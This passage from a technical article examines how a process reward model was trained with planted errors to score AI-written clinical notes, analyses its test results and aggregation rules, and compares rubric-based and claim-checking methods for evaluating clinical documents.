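| Incompleteness | Delete a step or a whole problem | 1.27 |

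To make a flawed note, the team replaced randomly chosen steps of the good note with errors from the pool and switched their labels from plus to minus. When they deleted a sentence, they gave the minus to that problem's completeness step, and when they deleted a problem, they gave it to the note's completeness step. Any error also switched the overall quality label to minus.

For the cough, suppose they delete the sentence about losartan and change the follow-up from four weeks to four months. The labels would be:

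| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| Problem: cough due to lisinopril | + |
| Dry cough for three weeks, no fever | + |
| Stop lisinopril | + |
| Is the cough problem complete? | − |
| Problem: follow-up instructions | + |
| Return in four months | − |
| Are the follow-up instructions complete? | + |
| Is the note complete? | + |
| Overall quality | − |

These labels continue past the first mistake, unlike those in most mathematical training data, so a true step after an error still gets a plus.

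The team used each written error only once. With thirty errors per conversation and about three and a half per flawed note, they had enough for eight or nine notes per conversation, and the actual average was 7.6.

Gemini Pro 1.5 also wrote twenty paraphrases of correct sentences for each conversation. The team swapped an average of 2.4 of them into each flawed note and kept their plus labels. The stated purpose was to vary the wording, but the paraphrases probably also kept the scorer from using style to detect errors. An older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, had written the good notes, so without paraphrases every sentence in the newer model's style would have been an error, and a scorer could have learned to recognise the style.

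The resulting dataset, PRM-Clinic, has 9,680 flawed notes from 1,272 conversations. Adding the 1,272 good notes gives 10,952 training examples. Doctors contributed to the list of error types, the format and the prompts, but nobody labelled steps by hand.

### Training and scoring

The scorer is a version of LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. Wang and colleagues kept the part that predicts the next word, which many discriminative PRMs replace. They gave the model the conversation followed by the note, and after every step they inserted one special token to mark the step's end and another for its label, plus or minus. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, as here, a reserved symbol, so the model can predict a label the same way it predicts the next word.

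Ordinary language-model training penalises the model for every token it predicts badly. The team compared four versions of that loss, which differ only in the set $I$ of positions that count:

$$L_I = -\sum_{i \in I} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $t_{<i}$ is everything before it. To see how much the choice matters, suppose a conversation has 1,200 tokens, the note has 200, and each of the note's fifteen steps adds one step token and one label token.

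| Tokens that count in the loss | Number in the example | Share that are labels |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the conversation | 1,430 | 1% |
| The note, with its step and label tokens | 230 | 7% |
| Step and label tokens | 30 | 50% |
| Label tokens | 15 | 100% |

The best scorer came from the version that counts the note but not the conversation. The last version did markedly worse than the others, even though the labels are all the scorer has to get right. The team argues that the model had never learned to write clinical notes, and that learning to predict a note from a conversation helps it judge one. Each conversation also appears in eight or nine training examples, so a loss that covers the conversation could lead the model to memorise it. The team's explanation is plausible, but the flawed notes complicate it, because a model that learns to predict their text also learns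 to write the mistakes.

To score a new note, a program splits it into the same kinds of steps, which requires the note to follow the expected layout. It puts a neutral placeholder where each label would go, then runs the model over the text once to get all the step scores. The score of step $t$ is the probability the model assigns to "plus" at that step's placeholder. The model writes no explanation. The score for the whole note is the product of the step scores, which the program computes as a sum of logarithms because multiplying many small numbers can give a result too small for a computer to represent accurately.

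The same model can serve as an ORM if only its score for the final step is used to rate the whole note. But this score may suffer from the way the model is trained. Each training example includes the true labels of the earlier steps, and the final label is minus exactly when one of those labels is minus. The model can therefore predict the final label from the earlier ones without evaluating the note, but when it scores a new note, those labels are replaced by placeholders. The team also trained a separate ORM on examples with every label but the last hidden, which removes this problem.

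### A note about a strained neck

Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with two notes on one visit, by a patient with neck pain after a car accident. The better note diagnoses neck strain and gives two drugs, Motrin and Flexeril, with their doses. It recommends rest and an ice pack, orders an MRI scan to rule out structural injury, and asks the patient to return in a week. Every step scored above 0.5. The other note has several bad steps:

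| Step | Score | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Start ibuprofen, with ice pack, heat wrap and neck brace | 0.0067 | Invented treatments |
| Is the neck strain problem complete? | 0.1066 | The MRI is missing |
| Description of a second problem, related to concussion | 0.0097 | Inaccurate description |
| Patient reported hearing loss, visual disturbances and memory loss | 0.0022 | Invented symptoms |
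| Return to clinic in one month | 0.0067 | Wrong interval |

The product of these five scores alone is about one in ten billion, so best-of-N selection would never choose this note over the other. The missing MRI contributes little to this. If a complete plan would have scored 0.95 on that step, the omission divides the note's score by about nine, while the wrong return date divides it by about 140. A doctor might well consider the missing MRI the more serious error. The scores measure how likely a step is to be correct, not how much harm an error could do, so a score of 0.01 lowers the product equally for a wrong date and an overlooked injury.

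The sentence about treatment shows a limit of the step size. Motrin is a brand of ibuprofen, and the better note also recommends an ice pack, so half of the sentence is apparently right. A score of 0.0067 flags the sentence without showing that the heat wrap and the neck brace are the errors. In another of the paper's examples, the note says a patient with asthma had lip swelling and diarrhoea after drinking. The patient did have diarrhoea but had denied any lip swelling, and the sentence scored 0.20, well above most of the errors in the examples. A scorer might give some partly false sentences a passing score because the rest of the sentence is true. Smaller steps would help with that, but there would be more of them to define and label.

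### How good the good notes were

All of the plus labels depend on the reference notes, which a model also wrote. These notes come from the team's earlier project on note writing, described in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). The team assembled two collections for that project. The smaller one, ACI-BENCH, has conversations by people with medical expertise and notes that experts had revised. The team found these notes too varied in style and quality to use as a standard, so they kept the conversations and had Gemini Pro 1.0 write new notes in a single format.

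The other collection, Dialogue-G, supplies about 95% of the conversations in PRM-Clinic. The team had Gemini Pro 1.0 turn existing sample notes into conversations, then turn each conversation back into a note. These synthetic conversations probably contain most of what a note needs, in tidy form, whereas people in a real consultation interrupt each other, change their minds and leave things unsaid.

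The synthetic text in Dialogue-G was much more predictable than the text in ACI-BENCH. Wang and colleagues' language model had a perplexity of 2.79 on Dialogue-G and 5.62 on ACI-BENCH. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point in a text. In the earlier project, they treated this difference as a reason to leave Dialogue-G out of the last stage of training. When they built the scorer, they inspected the synthetic conversations and found that some were too brief or unrealistic. They asked Gemini to rate the conversations, with a prompt that warned of oddities such as a newborn who speaks. Only 5,854 of the 10,952 training examples came from conversations rated high, but the best scorer used all 10,952.

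Gemini also rated the reference notes, but those ratings turned out to be less accurate and were discarded. The plus labels in most of the data therefore depend on the general quality of Gemini's notes. A blinded study of 40 ACI-BENCH conversations gives some evidence of that quality. Three physicians gave Gemini's notes slightly higher average marks than doctors' notes for accuracy, completeness and readiness for use. But one of the physicians marked 22 of Gemini's notes below the maximum for accuracy or completeness, and judged that one of them could cause mild to moderate harm. If notes like these are among the references, some false steps are labeled plus. Omissions are a worse problem, because the completeness labels define a complete note as whatever Gemini included. If Gemini tends to leave out some kind of detail, the scorer learns to treat notes without it as complete.

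### Planted errors and natural ones

Flawed notes in PRM-Clinic have an average of 4.8 errors each, split almost equally among the four types. Notes from working scribes probably look different. In the CREOLA figures that Respan cites, omissions were more than twice as common as hallucinations (3.45% versus 1.47%), though 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with only 17% of the omissions. Since the scores are supposed to be probabilities, a scorer trained on heavily damaged notes may score steps in ordinary notes too low. Its rankings could still be accurate, but a clinic that wanted to flag every line below 0.5 would first have to check that threshold on its own notes.

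Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. The swap changes only one step, so a plan might start one drug while a later sentence gives instructions for another. A scorer can detect that inconsistency without checking the conversation. When a scribe transcribes a drug's name incorrectly, it may well use the wrong name throughout, which leaves the note consistent. Mathematical scorers already seem to rely heavily on consistency within the text, and this training data could train a clinical scorer to do the same.

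SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a natural error that would be hard to plant by these methods. It comes from a study in which Fox, Markham and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one test scenario, a clinician suggests a thumb spica (a rigid splint) for a sore wrist, then decides on a wrist brace instead. One scribe's note recorded the spica as applied. This is a factual inaccuracy by the PRM-Clinic definitions, since the conversation mentions the splint but does not support the statement. However, the prompt's examples are simple substitutions, such as the wrong side of the body or the wrong number of months. A scorer can catch many of those by checking whether the note's words occur in the conversation. That check would miss the splint error because "thumb spica" does occur, so the scorer has to follow the conversation to the point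 where the clinician takes the suggestion back.

### One specialty's format

The definition of a step assumes a numbered list of problems, with an assessment and a plan under each. A panel of internal medicine physicians at one organisation agreed on this "best practice" format, and Wang and colleagues warn that it may not suit other organisations or specialties such as orthopaedic surgery. Doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology and in emergency medicine often disagreed with the internists about which notes they preferred, including how long a note should be and whether it should address other doctors or the patient.

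Such disagreements affect the labels. A sentence brief enough for an internist might count as unhelpful in a note for the patient, and whether a note is complete depends on who will read it. The team expects that a different specialty may need a new format and new step definitions. The software for swapping in errors and training the model could stay the same, but doctors in that specialty would first have to agree on what a good note looks like.

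## Clinical notes: what the step scorer got right and wrong

Wang and colleagues ran two main tests, each on 80 conversations not used to train the scorer. In the first, the scorer had to rank a good note for each conversation above several versions of it with planted errors. In the second, it had to pick the physicians' preferred note from three written by LLaMA-Clinic, a note-writing model from the team's earlier project.

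| Method | Finds the good note | Finds the preferred note |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, product of all step scores | 98.8% (79 of 80) | 56.2% (45 of 80) |
| Same model, final step's score only | 98.8% (79) | 51.2% (41) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 as LLM judge | 93.8% (75) | 50.0% (40) |
| Separate ORM | 70.0% (56) | 37.5% (30) |
| Guessing | about 12% | 33.3% |

The 12% figure is based on the assumption that the test had as many flawed notes per conversation as the training data. The scorer made one mistake on the first test and 35 on the second.

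### Finding the good note

A result of 98.8% does not mean that the scorer finds 98.8% of errors. The team made the flawed test notes the same way as the training notes, which had 4.8 errors each on average, and a scorer can reject such a note after noticing only one or two of them. Suppose every flawed note has five errors, and a scorer catches each with probability 0.7 and never doubts a correct step. Its chance of catching at least one error in each of eight flawed notes is

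$$(1 - 0.3^5)^8 \approx 0.98$$

So a scorer that misses three errors in ten could do about as well on this test as the real one did. A doctor who relied on the scores to decide which lines to check would be worse off than the 98% suggests. Both main tests count notes, so neither measures the share of bad steps the scorer finds.

A later project did count steps. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer for biological protocols, the written instructions for laboratory experiments. They describe the clinical scorer as a close precedent, and they too started from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and used a language model to put errors into good texts. On 2,649 test protocols, their scorer found 70% of the bad steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were bad. Nearly all the flawed protocols had a single error, so when the scorer missed one, there was rarely another in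 the same protocol for it to catch.

### A lead of five notes

On the preference test, the scorer clearly did better than guessing. It is much less clear that it did better than Gemini, since the difference is 45 notes against 40. The usual 95% interval for the scorer's accuracy is

$$0.5625 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5625 \times 0.4375}{80}}$$

or about 45% to 67%, which includes Gemini's 50%.

Comparing two methods case by case can be more sensitive than looking at an interval, because it uses only the cases where one was right and the other wrong. The evidence for the scorer is strongest if it got right all 40 cases that Gemini did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five would favour the same method with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5 \approx 0.06$, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The same calculation for the four-note lead on the error test gives at least 0.13.

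Another problem is that the team used the same 80 preference cases both to choose the scorer and aggregation rule and to measure the resulting 56.2%. They trained fourteen versions of the scorer, with different losses and selections of data, and reported each version's best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) on those cases. They then tried nine aggregation rules on the best version and kept the product because it scored highest. Choosing this way favours lucky results as well as good models. One version scored 48.8% at its chosen checkpoint but 43.8% at the end of training.

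The fourteen versions averaged 46.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If all of them had a true accuracy of 46.3%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 5.6 points in independent tests of 80 cases. In that case, the best of the fourteen would score about 56% on average. Some of the differences are probably real, because the versions were tested on the same 80 cases and chance would therefore separate them less than in independent tests. But the results do not establish that the winning version is better than the others, and it would probably score lower on new cases. Shao and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their checkpoint and thresholds on 2,515 protocols outside the test set.

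The baselines are also old. Gemini Pro 1.5 dates from 2024. The final version of the paper adds OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, the latter from early 2025, and reports that o3-mini was the strongest baseline on preference. If it beat Gemini's 40 and stayed below the scorer's 45, it picked between 41 and 44 notes correctly. Newer models also did better than older ones within each family. A general model from 2026 could easily close a gap of four notes or fewer.

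Gemini also had less information than the physicians. Its prompt included an instruction to pick the best note and give reasons, but no criteria. The physicians had chosen partly by how closely a note followed the team's preferred format, and the scorer's training data included thousands of examples of that format. A judge with a rubric that described the format might have done better.

Later comparisons gave mixed results. In Shao and colleagues' tests, general models from 2026 were much worse than the trained scorer at finding bad steps. The scorer's $F_1$, which here combines the share of bad steps found with the share of flags that were right, was 76.9, compared with 47.8 for GPT-6-luna and 57.7 for the best of the other general models. Several of the general models were the small, fast versions of their families. The scorer had also learned from thousands of examples what its makers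 counted as an error, while the general models had only a prompt.

A newer judge doesn't necessarily match doctors' preferences more closely. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), frontier models and human specialists judged the same answers to clinical questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best but not about the order of the rest. The average rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones) was −0.20 for GPT-5.5, partly because it favoured its own answers, and −0.07 for a panel of several models. These results are only loosely comparable to choosing among three drafts of a note, because the judges were ranking AI systems.

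### Combining the step scores

The nine aggregation rules gave very different results on the preference test, even though the step scores were the same each time.

| Rule | Accuracy | Notes out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 56.2% | 45 |
| Mean | 55.0% | 44 |
| Last step | 51.2% | 41 |
| Geometric mean | 50.0% | 40 |
| Median | 46.2% | 37 |
| Minimum | 45.0% | 36 |
| Maximum | 42.5% | 34 |
| Number of steps above 0.5 | 38.8% | 31 |
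| Sum | 37.5% | 30 |

Length explains part of this. When notes have the same number of steps, the sum ranks them exactly as the mean does, and the product ranks them exactly as the geometric mean does, so the gaps within those two pairs must come from candidates of different lengths. The sum, which favours longer notes, got 14 fewer right than the mean, while the product, which favours shorter notes, got five more right than the geometric mean. The internists in this test seem to have preferred shorter notes, so some of the product's success may come from its penalty on length rather than from better assessment of the steps. A simple control would be to always pick the shortest of the three notes and count how often that matches the physicians' choice.

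Length can't explain why the minimum did worse than the mean. In mathematics, the case for the minimum is that one false step invalidates a proof. A note with one false sentence still contains a diagnosis and a plan, and a doctor can correct the sentence before signing. The minimum doesn't reflect how much else would need correcting. If one note has a step at 0.05 and nine at 0.95, and another has four steps at 0.10 and six at 0.95, the minimum ranks the second note higher, while the mean ranks the first higher, at 0.86 to 0.61.

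| Rule | One very doubtful step | Four doubtful steps |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.00007 |

The minimum ranks the second note higher, though most doctors would presumably rather fix one line than four.

A false alarm also does more damage under the minimum. If a scorer wrongly gives a good sentence 0.05, that one mistake sets the note's score, and longer notes have more sentences where this can happen. The mean spreads the mistake over all the steps. The geometric mean weighs the lowest scores more heavily than the mean but less than the minimum, and its accuracy also fell between theirs. That pattern fits the explanation, but accuracy differed by only four notes from one rule to the next.

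In radiology, scoring a report by its lowest sentence score has had mixed results. Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, trained scorers to judge each sentence of chest X-ray reports written by a model called MAIRA-2. They then discarded the lowest-scoring reports and measured how well the rest agreed with radiologists' reports on the findings. Agreement generally rose fastest when they scored each report by the mean or geometric mean of its sentence scores. Discarding the worst tenth by the mean raised the agreement score from 0.329 to 0.344.

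When the researchers instead chose one report from 128 candidates, the minimum did well if they grouped the candidates by their reported findings, added up the scores in each group, and took the top report from the group with the highest total. This is a weighted vote on the findings, so the rule for combining sentence scores matters less. With the mean, grouping raised agreement from 0.308 to 0.357. Majority voting can therefore help with some documents, if a program can reduce each one to a short list of findings.

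### What mattered in training

The fourteen versions differed in which tokens counted in the loss and which examples the team used. The main comparisons use eight of them. The "product" and "final" columns show results from the same model and differ only in whether the note's score comes from all the steps or the last one.

| Tokens in the loss | Training examples | Errors: product | Errors: final | Preference: product | Preference: final |
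|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | All | 95.0 | 97.5 | 46.2 | 38.8 |
| Labels | All | 77.5 | 11.2 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| Steps and labels | All | 90.0 | 92.5 | 48.8 | 42.5 |
| Note | All | 91.2 | 96.2 | 55.0 | 48.8 |
| Everything | All, plus paraphrases | 97.5 | 98.8 | 43.8 | 40.0 |
| Note | All, plus paraphrases | 98.8 | 98.8 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| Everything | High-quality conversations | 97.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 46.2 |
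| Note | High-quality conversations | 87.5 | 96.2 | 35.0 | 32.5 |

Leaving the conversation out of the loss raised preference accuracy by seven notes but lowered error detection by three. Adding paraphrases then raised error detection from 91.2% to 98.8%. Paraphrases had little effect on preference: the scorer got one more note right with this loss, and two fewer when the loss also covered the conversation. This makes sense if paraphrases mainly keep the scorer from using style to spot the planted errors.

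The effect of filtering the data is harder to explain. Keeping only the high-quality conversations helped slightly when everything counted in the loss, but cut preference accuracy from 55.0% to 35.0% when only the note counted. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small training set may leave the scorer dependent on what it can learn from the conversations. But removing only the low-quality conversations, just 8% of the examples, also lowered accuracy by about six points when only the note counted. A shortage of data seems unlikely to explain that drop, which could easily be noise given the 80 test cases.

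The firmest finding is that training on step labels helps even when the step scores are discarded. Using its final score alone, the model trained on step labels found 79 good notes and 41 preferred ones, compared with 56 and 30 for the separate ORM, which was trained only on a label for the whole note. Shao and colleagues found a smaller benefit for protocols. Their scorer, which rates the whole protocol with a separate output instead of combining the step scores, reached an $F_1$ of 84.1, compared with 80.2 for a model trained without step labels. The clinical gap may be larger partly because the separate ORM was trained on only one label per note, among hundreds of other tokens.

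It is less certain whether the step scores help in selecting a note. On the preference test, their product beat the final score in all fourteen versions, but the team had chosen the checkpoints by the product's accuracy on that same test. On planted errors, which weren't used to choose the checkpoints, the final score did better in ten versions, worse in two and equally well in two. Step labels may therefore improve note selection mainly through their effect on training.

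One of the exceptions is the version that counted only label tokens, whose final score did no better than guessing. It may have learned to predict the final label from the earlier ones, which would explain the failure, since a new note lacks those labels. But the other versions could have used the same shortcut, and their final scores worked well. Perhaps learning to predict the steps and the text as well made them less dependent on it.

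### What the physicians chose

The two tests often favoured different versions of the scorer, so Wang and colleagues had physicians compare the notes each version picked to find out which test better predicted good choices in practice. LLaMA-Clinic wrote 2,000 candidate notes for each of 40 further conversations, half of the notes at settings that make a model's wording unusually random. Each version of the scorer picked the note it rated highest, if possible from those in which every step scored above 0.5. At least three of the nine physicians judged each comparison, without knowing which version had picked which note, and the majority view was used.

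| Comparison | Favoured version: preference / errors | Other version: preference / errors |
|---|---|---|
| Better on both tests | 56.2 / 98.8 | 33.8 / 86.2 |
| Better on preference only | 55.0 / 91.2 | 43.8 / 91.2 |
| Better on errors only | 45.0 / 96.2 | 45.0 / 86.2 |

The physicians favoured the version with the higher test results in all three comparisons. So both tests measure something that matters in practice, and the 56.2% is not due only to luck and selection. Wang and colleagues add that preference accuracy seemed to have more influence. That conclusion depends on two pairs of models and 40 conversations, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way on a win rate.

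All three comparisons are between versions of the scorer, so they don't show how much better the chosen notes were than a random candidate or the note an LLM judge would have picked. The ten highest-scoring notes for each conversation came most often from the ordinary, less random settings. This is a reassuring sign that, even with so many candidates to choose from, the scorer was not regularly giving its top scores to strange text.

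### Why error detection and preference came apart

Across the fourteen versions, the correlation between accuracy on the two tests was 0.54. Without the version that counted only label tokens, which did badly on both, the correlation was 0.34. One version found 98.8% of the good notes but only 43.8% of the preferred ones.

Part of the reason is that the preference test is harder. In the error test, the flawed note typically has several planted mistakes, while the good one has no known mistakes. The three notes in the preference test all came from one model at the same stage of training, so they were probably much more alike. If all three were accurate, or had similar mistakes, an error detector would have little basis for choosing among them.

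Physicians also consider more than errors. The preference labels came from the LLaMA-Clinic project, whose paper was titled *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* in an earlier version (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024). Three internists picked the best and worst of three notes by correctness, readiness for clinical use and adherence to the format. In the final evaluation, other physicians rated LLaMA-Clinic's notes slightly below doctors' own for accuracy (4.2 against 4.3 out of 5), slightly above them for completeness (4.2 against 4.1), and about equal in readiness for use. The team concluded that doctors who will edit a note anyway may accept a small inaccuracy if the note needs fewer changes overall. The differences are too small to prove this, but such a tradeoff would help explain why the mean did better than the minimum.

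The later study of the scorer's choices asked physicians for a subjective judgment. Its instructions listed accuracy, completeness and helpfulness as things to consider, but told physicians to choose the note they would rather use with a real patient, and allowed ties. No scorer can match such choices every time, because another competent physician would not do so either. The scorer's 56.2% should therefore be compared with the rate at which two internists pick the same note. It would look much better if that rate were 65% than if it were 95%.

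That ceiling is probably lower across specialties, because doctors in other fields often disagreed with the internists about length and audience. The team reported results only for internists. Another specialty might need a different aggregation rule as well as different labels, because multiplying the step scores favors short notes and some doctors want fuller ones. The best length depends on who will read the note, but error labels are easier to share across specialties because a drug that nobody mentioned is wrong for every reader.

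### Another generator, the same format

Wang and colleagues call both main tests "out-of-distribution", a term for data that differ from what a model saw in training. The difference here is that Gemini wrote the good notes in the training data, while LLaMA-Clinic wrote the notes in the tests.

The two generators are closely related. The team trained LLaMA-Clinic on Gemini's notes and then, over several rounds, trained it to favour Gemini's note over its own. Both models follow the internists' format, and the scorer reads only the Assessment and Plan. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared words, LLaMA-Clinic's notes scored 0.52 against Gemini's and 0.46 against physicians'. The mistakes in the error test also came from the same procedure as those in training.

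Under these conditions, changing the generator did not reduce error detection. The scorer found 98.8% of the good notes both for LLaMA-Clinic and for the synthetic conversations with Gemini's notes. Thomas and colleagues tested a harder change. They trained scorers on mistakes that MAIRA-2 really made, then used them to score reports by another model, CheXagent. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random correct sentence scores higher than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. It fell from 0.83 to 0.73 for a small scorer and from 0.84 to 0.75 for a larger one, although the type of document stayed the same.

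These scorers take the clinical request and the report as input, but not the X-ray, so they must have learned which kinds of sentence tend to be false. Some of those patterns are probably specific to one generator. A rival method that uses MAIRA-2's internal activations did worse, scoring below 0.5 on the new reports. The labels were also imperfect, because they came from a model that compared each report with the radiologist's and was right 80% of the time on its own test.

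The drop matters because Wang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use a PRM to compare scribes from different vendors and to monitor a scribe after each update. Both uses would involve scoring notes from generators that the PRM has not seen, possibly in different formats and with different typical mistakes. The team says that such scorers first need validation on real-world data, and that the list of error types should grow.

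A test of transfer between domains would change the kind of document and what counts as an error, not just the generator. Shao and colleagues ran such a test on biological protocols, using VersaPRM, a scorer that Zeng and colleagues had trained on academic questions. VersaPRM's AUROC for bad steps was 0.79, compared with 0.95 for the scorer that Shao and colleagues had trained on protocols.

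## Clinical documents judged by rubric or by claim

A hospital can check its notes without training a scorer. It can have a general model score them against a rubric, or have a model compare each statement in a document with the patient's record. Neither method needs thousands of labelled steps, and researchers have tested both on real patient records, whereas most of the conversations used to build the Mayo Clinic scorer were synthetic.

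### Marks for nine attributes

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) introduced the PDSQI-9 rubric. It adapts PDQI-9, an older instrument for notes written by doctors, to summaries written by language models. In the study, models summarised three to five earlier notes for a doctor about to see the patient. Raters scored eight attributes from 1 to 5 and the ninth as yes or no.

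| Attribute | What earns the best mark |
|---|---|
| Cited | Every statement has a correct source, ordered by relevance |
| Accurate | Every statement traces back to the notes |
| Thorough | Nothing relevant is missing |
| Useful | The content and level of detail suit the doctor who will read it |
| Organized | The order is logical by both time and problem |
| Comprehensible | The language is plain and familiar |
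| Succinct | There are no spare words or repetitions |
| Synthesized | The facts add up to a clinical overview |
| Stigmatizing | No wording blames or labels the patient |

The scale for "Thorough" distinguishes omissions by importance. An omission is pertinent if the missing detail would prompt someone to act, and potentially pertinent if it would only be useful to know. For example, leaving out a specialist's request that the family doctor order a bone scan is pertinent, but leaving out a scan the specialist has already ordered is only potentially pertinent. A document with one pertinent omission can score at most 3, and one with several minor omissions can still score 4, but the score doesn't show which details are missing.

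Seven physicians completed 779 evaluations, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.867. An ICC measures how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between the texts, as opposed to disagreement between the raters. The version used here is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{MS_{\text{texts}} - MS_{\text{error}}}{MS_{\text{texts}}}$$

where $MS_{\text{texts}}$ measures how much the average scores vary from text to text, and $MS_{\text{error}}$ measures the variation that remains after allowing for each text's average and each rater's general leniency. Because the formula removes leniency, a judge that gives 2, 3 and 4 where physicians give 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect ICC, even though it never gives the right mark. The formula also describes the average of $k$ raters, which is steadier than any one of them. With five raters, an ICC of 0.867 corresponds to only about 0.57 for a single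 physician.

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested whether a model could mark the same 200 summaries, keeping 40 for the test and the rest for development. Each judge received the patient's notes, the summary, the rubric and the intended reader's specialty. The researchers ran each judge seven times and compared its median marks with the physicians' medians. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in the prompt, had an ICC of 0.818 with the physicians. It took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, whereas physicians took about ten minutes. Replacing one physician with it did not significantly change the group's ICC.

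The 0.818 is not directly comparable with the physicians' 0.867, because it measures agreement between two sets of medians rather than among individual raters. An ICC of 0.818 here corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.69 between the two sets. The judge was also lenient, typically giving the physicians' mark or one point more, and this form of ICC does not penalise that. A hospital that rejected every summary the judge marked below 4 would therefore accept some that physicians would reject.

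The choice of summaries probably raised the ICC too. For half of them, the prompts contained only instructions for writing badly, such as adding falsehoods or leaving things out. A wider spread in quality raises the ICC even if raters disagree just as much about each text. Drafts from one working scribe would vary less in quality. On a second task, lists of diagnoses for 31 patients, the same judge's ICC was 0.710.

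### When the average and the preference disagree

In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) used a modified PDQI-9 to compare an ambient scribe's notes with physicians' notes. Suki, the company that ran the study, made the scribe. For each of 97 recorded visits in five specialties, the scribe wrote one note and a physician who had not been at the visit wrote another from the same recording. Two clinicians scored both notes without knowing which one the scribe had written.

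| Measure | Physicians' notes | Scribe's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all attributes | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Reviews reporting a hallucination | 20% | 31% |
| Reviews preferring this note | 39% | 47% |

The physicians' notes scored higher on average, but reviewers more often preferred the scribe's. The reviewers evidently didn't weight every attribute equally, as the average does. They preferred the scribe's note in 70% and 50% of cases in cardiology, but in only 6% and 29% in obstetrics and gynaecology. Only one physician wrote the comparison notes in each specialty, so some of this difference may reflect how well each physician writes.

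The hallucination figures come from a single yes-or-no question. In *One note in three*, the census of three commercial scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the results reflect the standard as much as the product. They also cite a 2017 study of emergency notes in which two raters' PDQI-9 scores correlated at 0.07. The Wisconsin team first trained its raters on shared examples, which may partly explain why they agreed more closely.

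### Checking one claim at a time

Claim checking starts from the statements in the document. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) check a hospital summary as follows:

1. A model rewrites the summary as atomic claims, which are simple statements that each assert one thing.
2. It does the same to the patient's other notes and stores the resulting facts in a searchable database.
3. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts.
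4. An LLM judge labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

One summary stated that a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. The retrieved facts showed that he was intubated for a procedure, so the system marked the claim "not supported", although only the stated reason was wrong.

Splitting text into units this small introduces errors. From a sentence listing several tests and several negative findings, the model extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show. Models also differ in how finely they divide a text. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which they differed by a factor of up to 2.6. The percentage of supported claims therefore depends partly on which model splits the text. A sentence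 with one false detail among three counts as one failure out of one if it stays whole, and one out of three if a model splits it.

To test the system, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients. For summaries written by a model, VeriFact matched their consensus on 88.8% of atomic claims and 92.7% of sentences. Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system exceeds the average clinician, but agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with another individual. If there were only two verdicts and clinicians erred independently, two who were each right 94% of the time would agree on only 89% of claims. By that rough estimate, VeriFact did worse than a clinician on claims and about as well on sentences.

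High agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are true. In the paper's example, the system found 27 of 30 claims supported. If those judgments were correct, a checker that approved every claim would have scored 90%. Clinicians agreed much less about the doubtful claims, which a checker is meant to catch.

The patient's record is also an imperfect reference, since it can contain old mistakes and leave out true information. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem with transcripts of therapy visits. If a therapist sees how a patient walks and writes it down, but nobody says it aloud, a checker that relied on the transcript would flag a correct observation.

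### Starting from the facts that must be there

VeriFact can't find omissions, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge, because it checks only what is in the text. Grolleau and colleagues' method, MedFactEval, instead starts with a senior physician picking three facts that a patient's discharge summary must contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Ten language models then vote on whether the summary includes each fact, and separately on whether it contradicts the fact.

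The researchers tested this on 30 patients, which gave 90 key facts, and used the majority view of seven physicians as the standard. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. For summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa was 81%, while physicians averaged 67% when each was compared with the other six. The jury found about 65% of the key facts in those summaries. If the physicians' majority found the same share, kappas of 81% and 67% mean agreement on roughly 82 and 77 of the 90 facts. The difference in kappa had an interval from −1 to 29 points, so the jury was at least about as reliable as one physician but not clearly better. For summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the jury's kappa was 75%, only two points above the physicians'.

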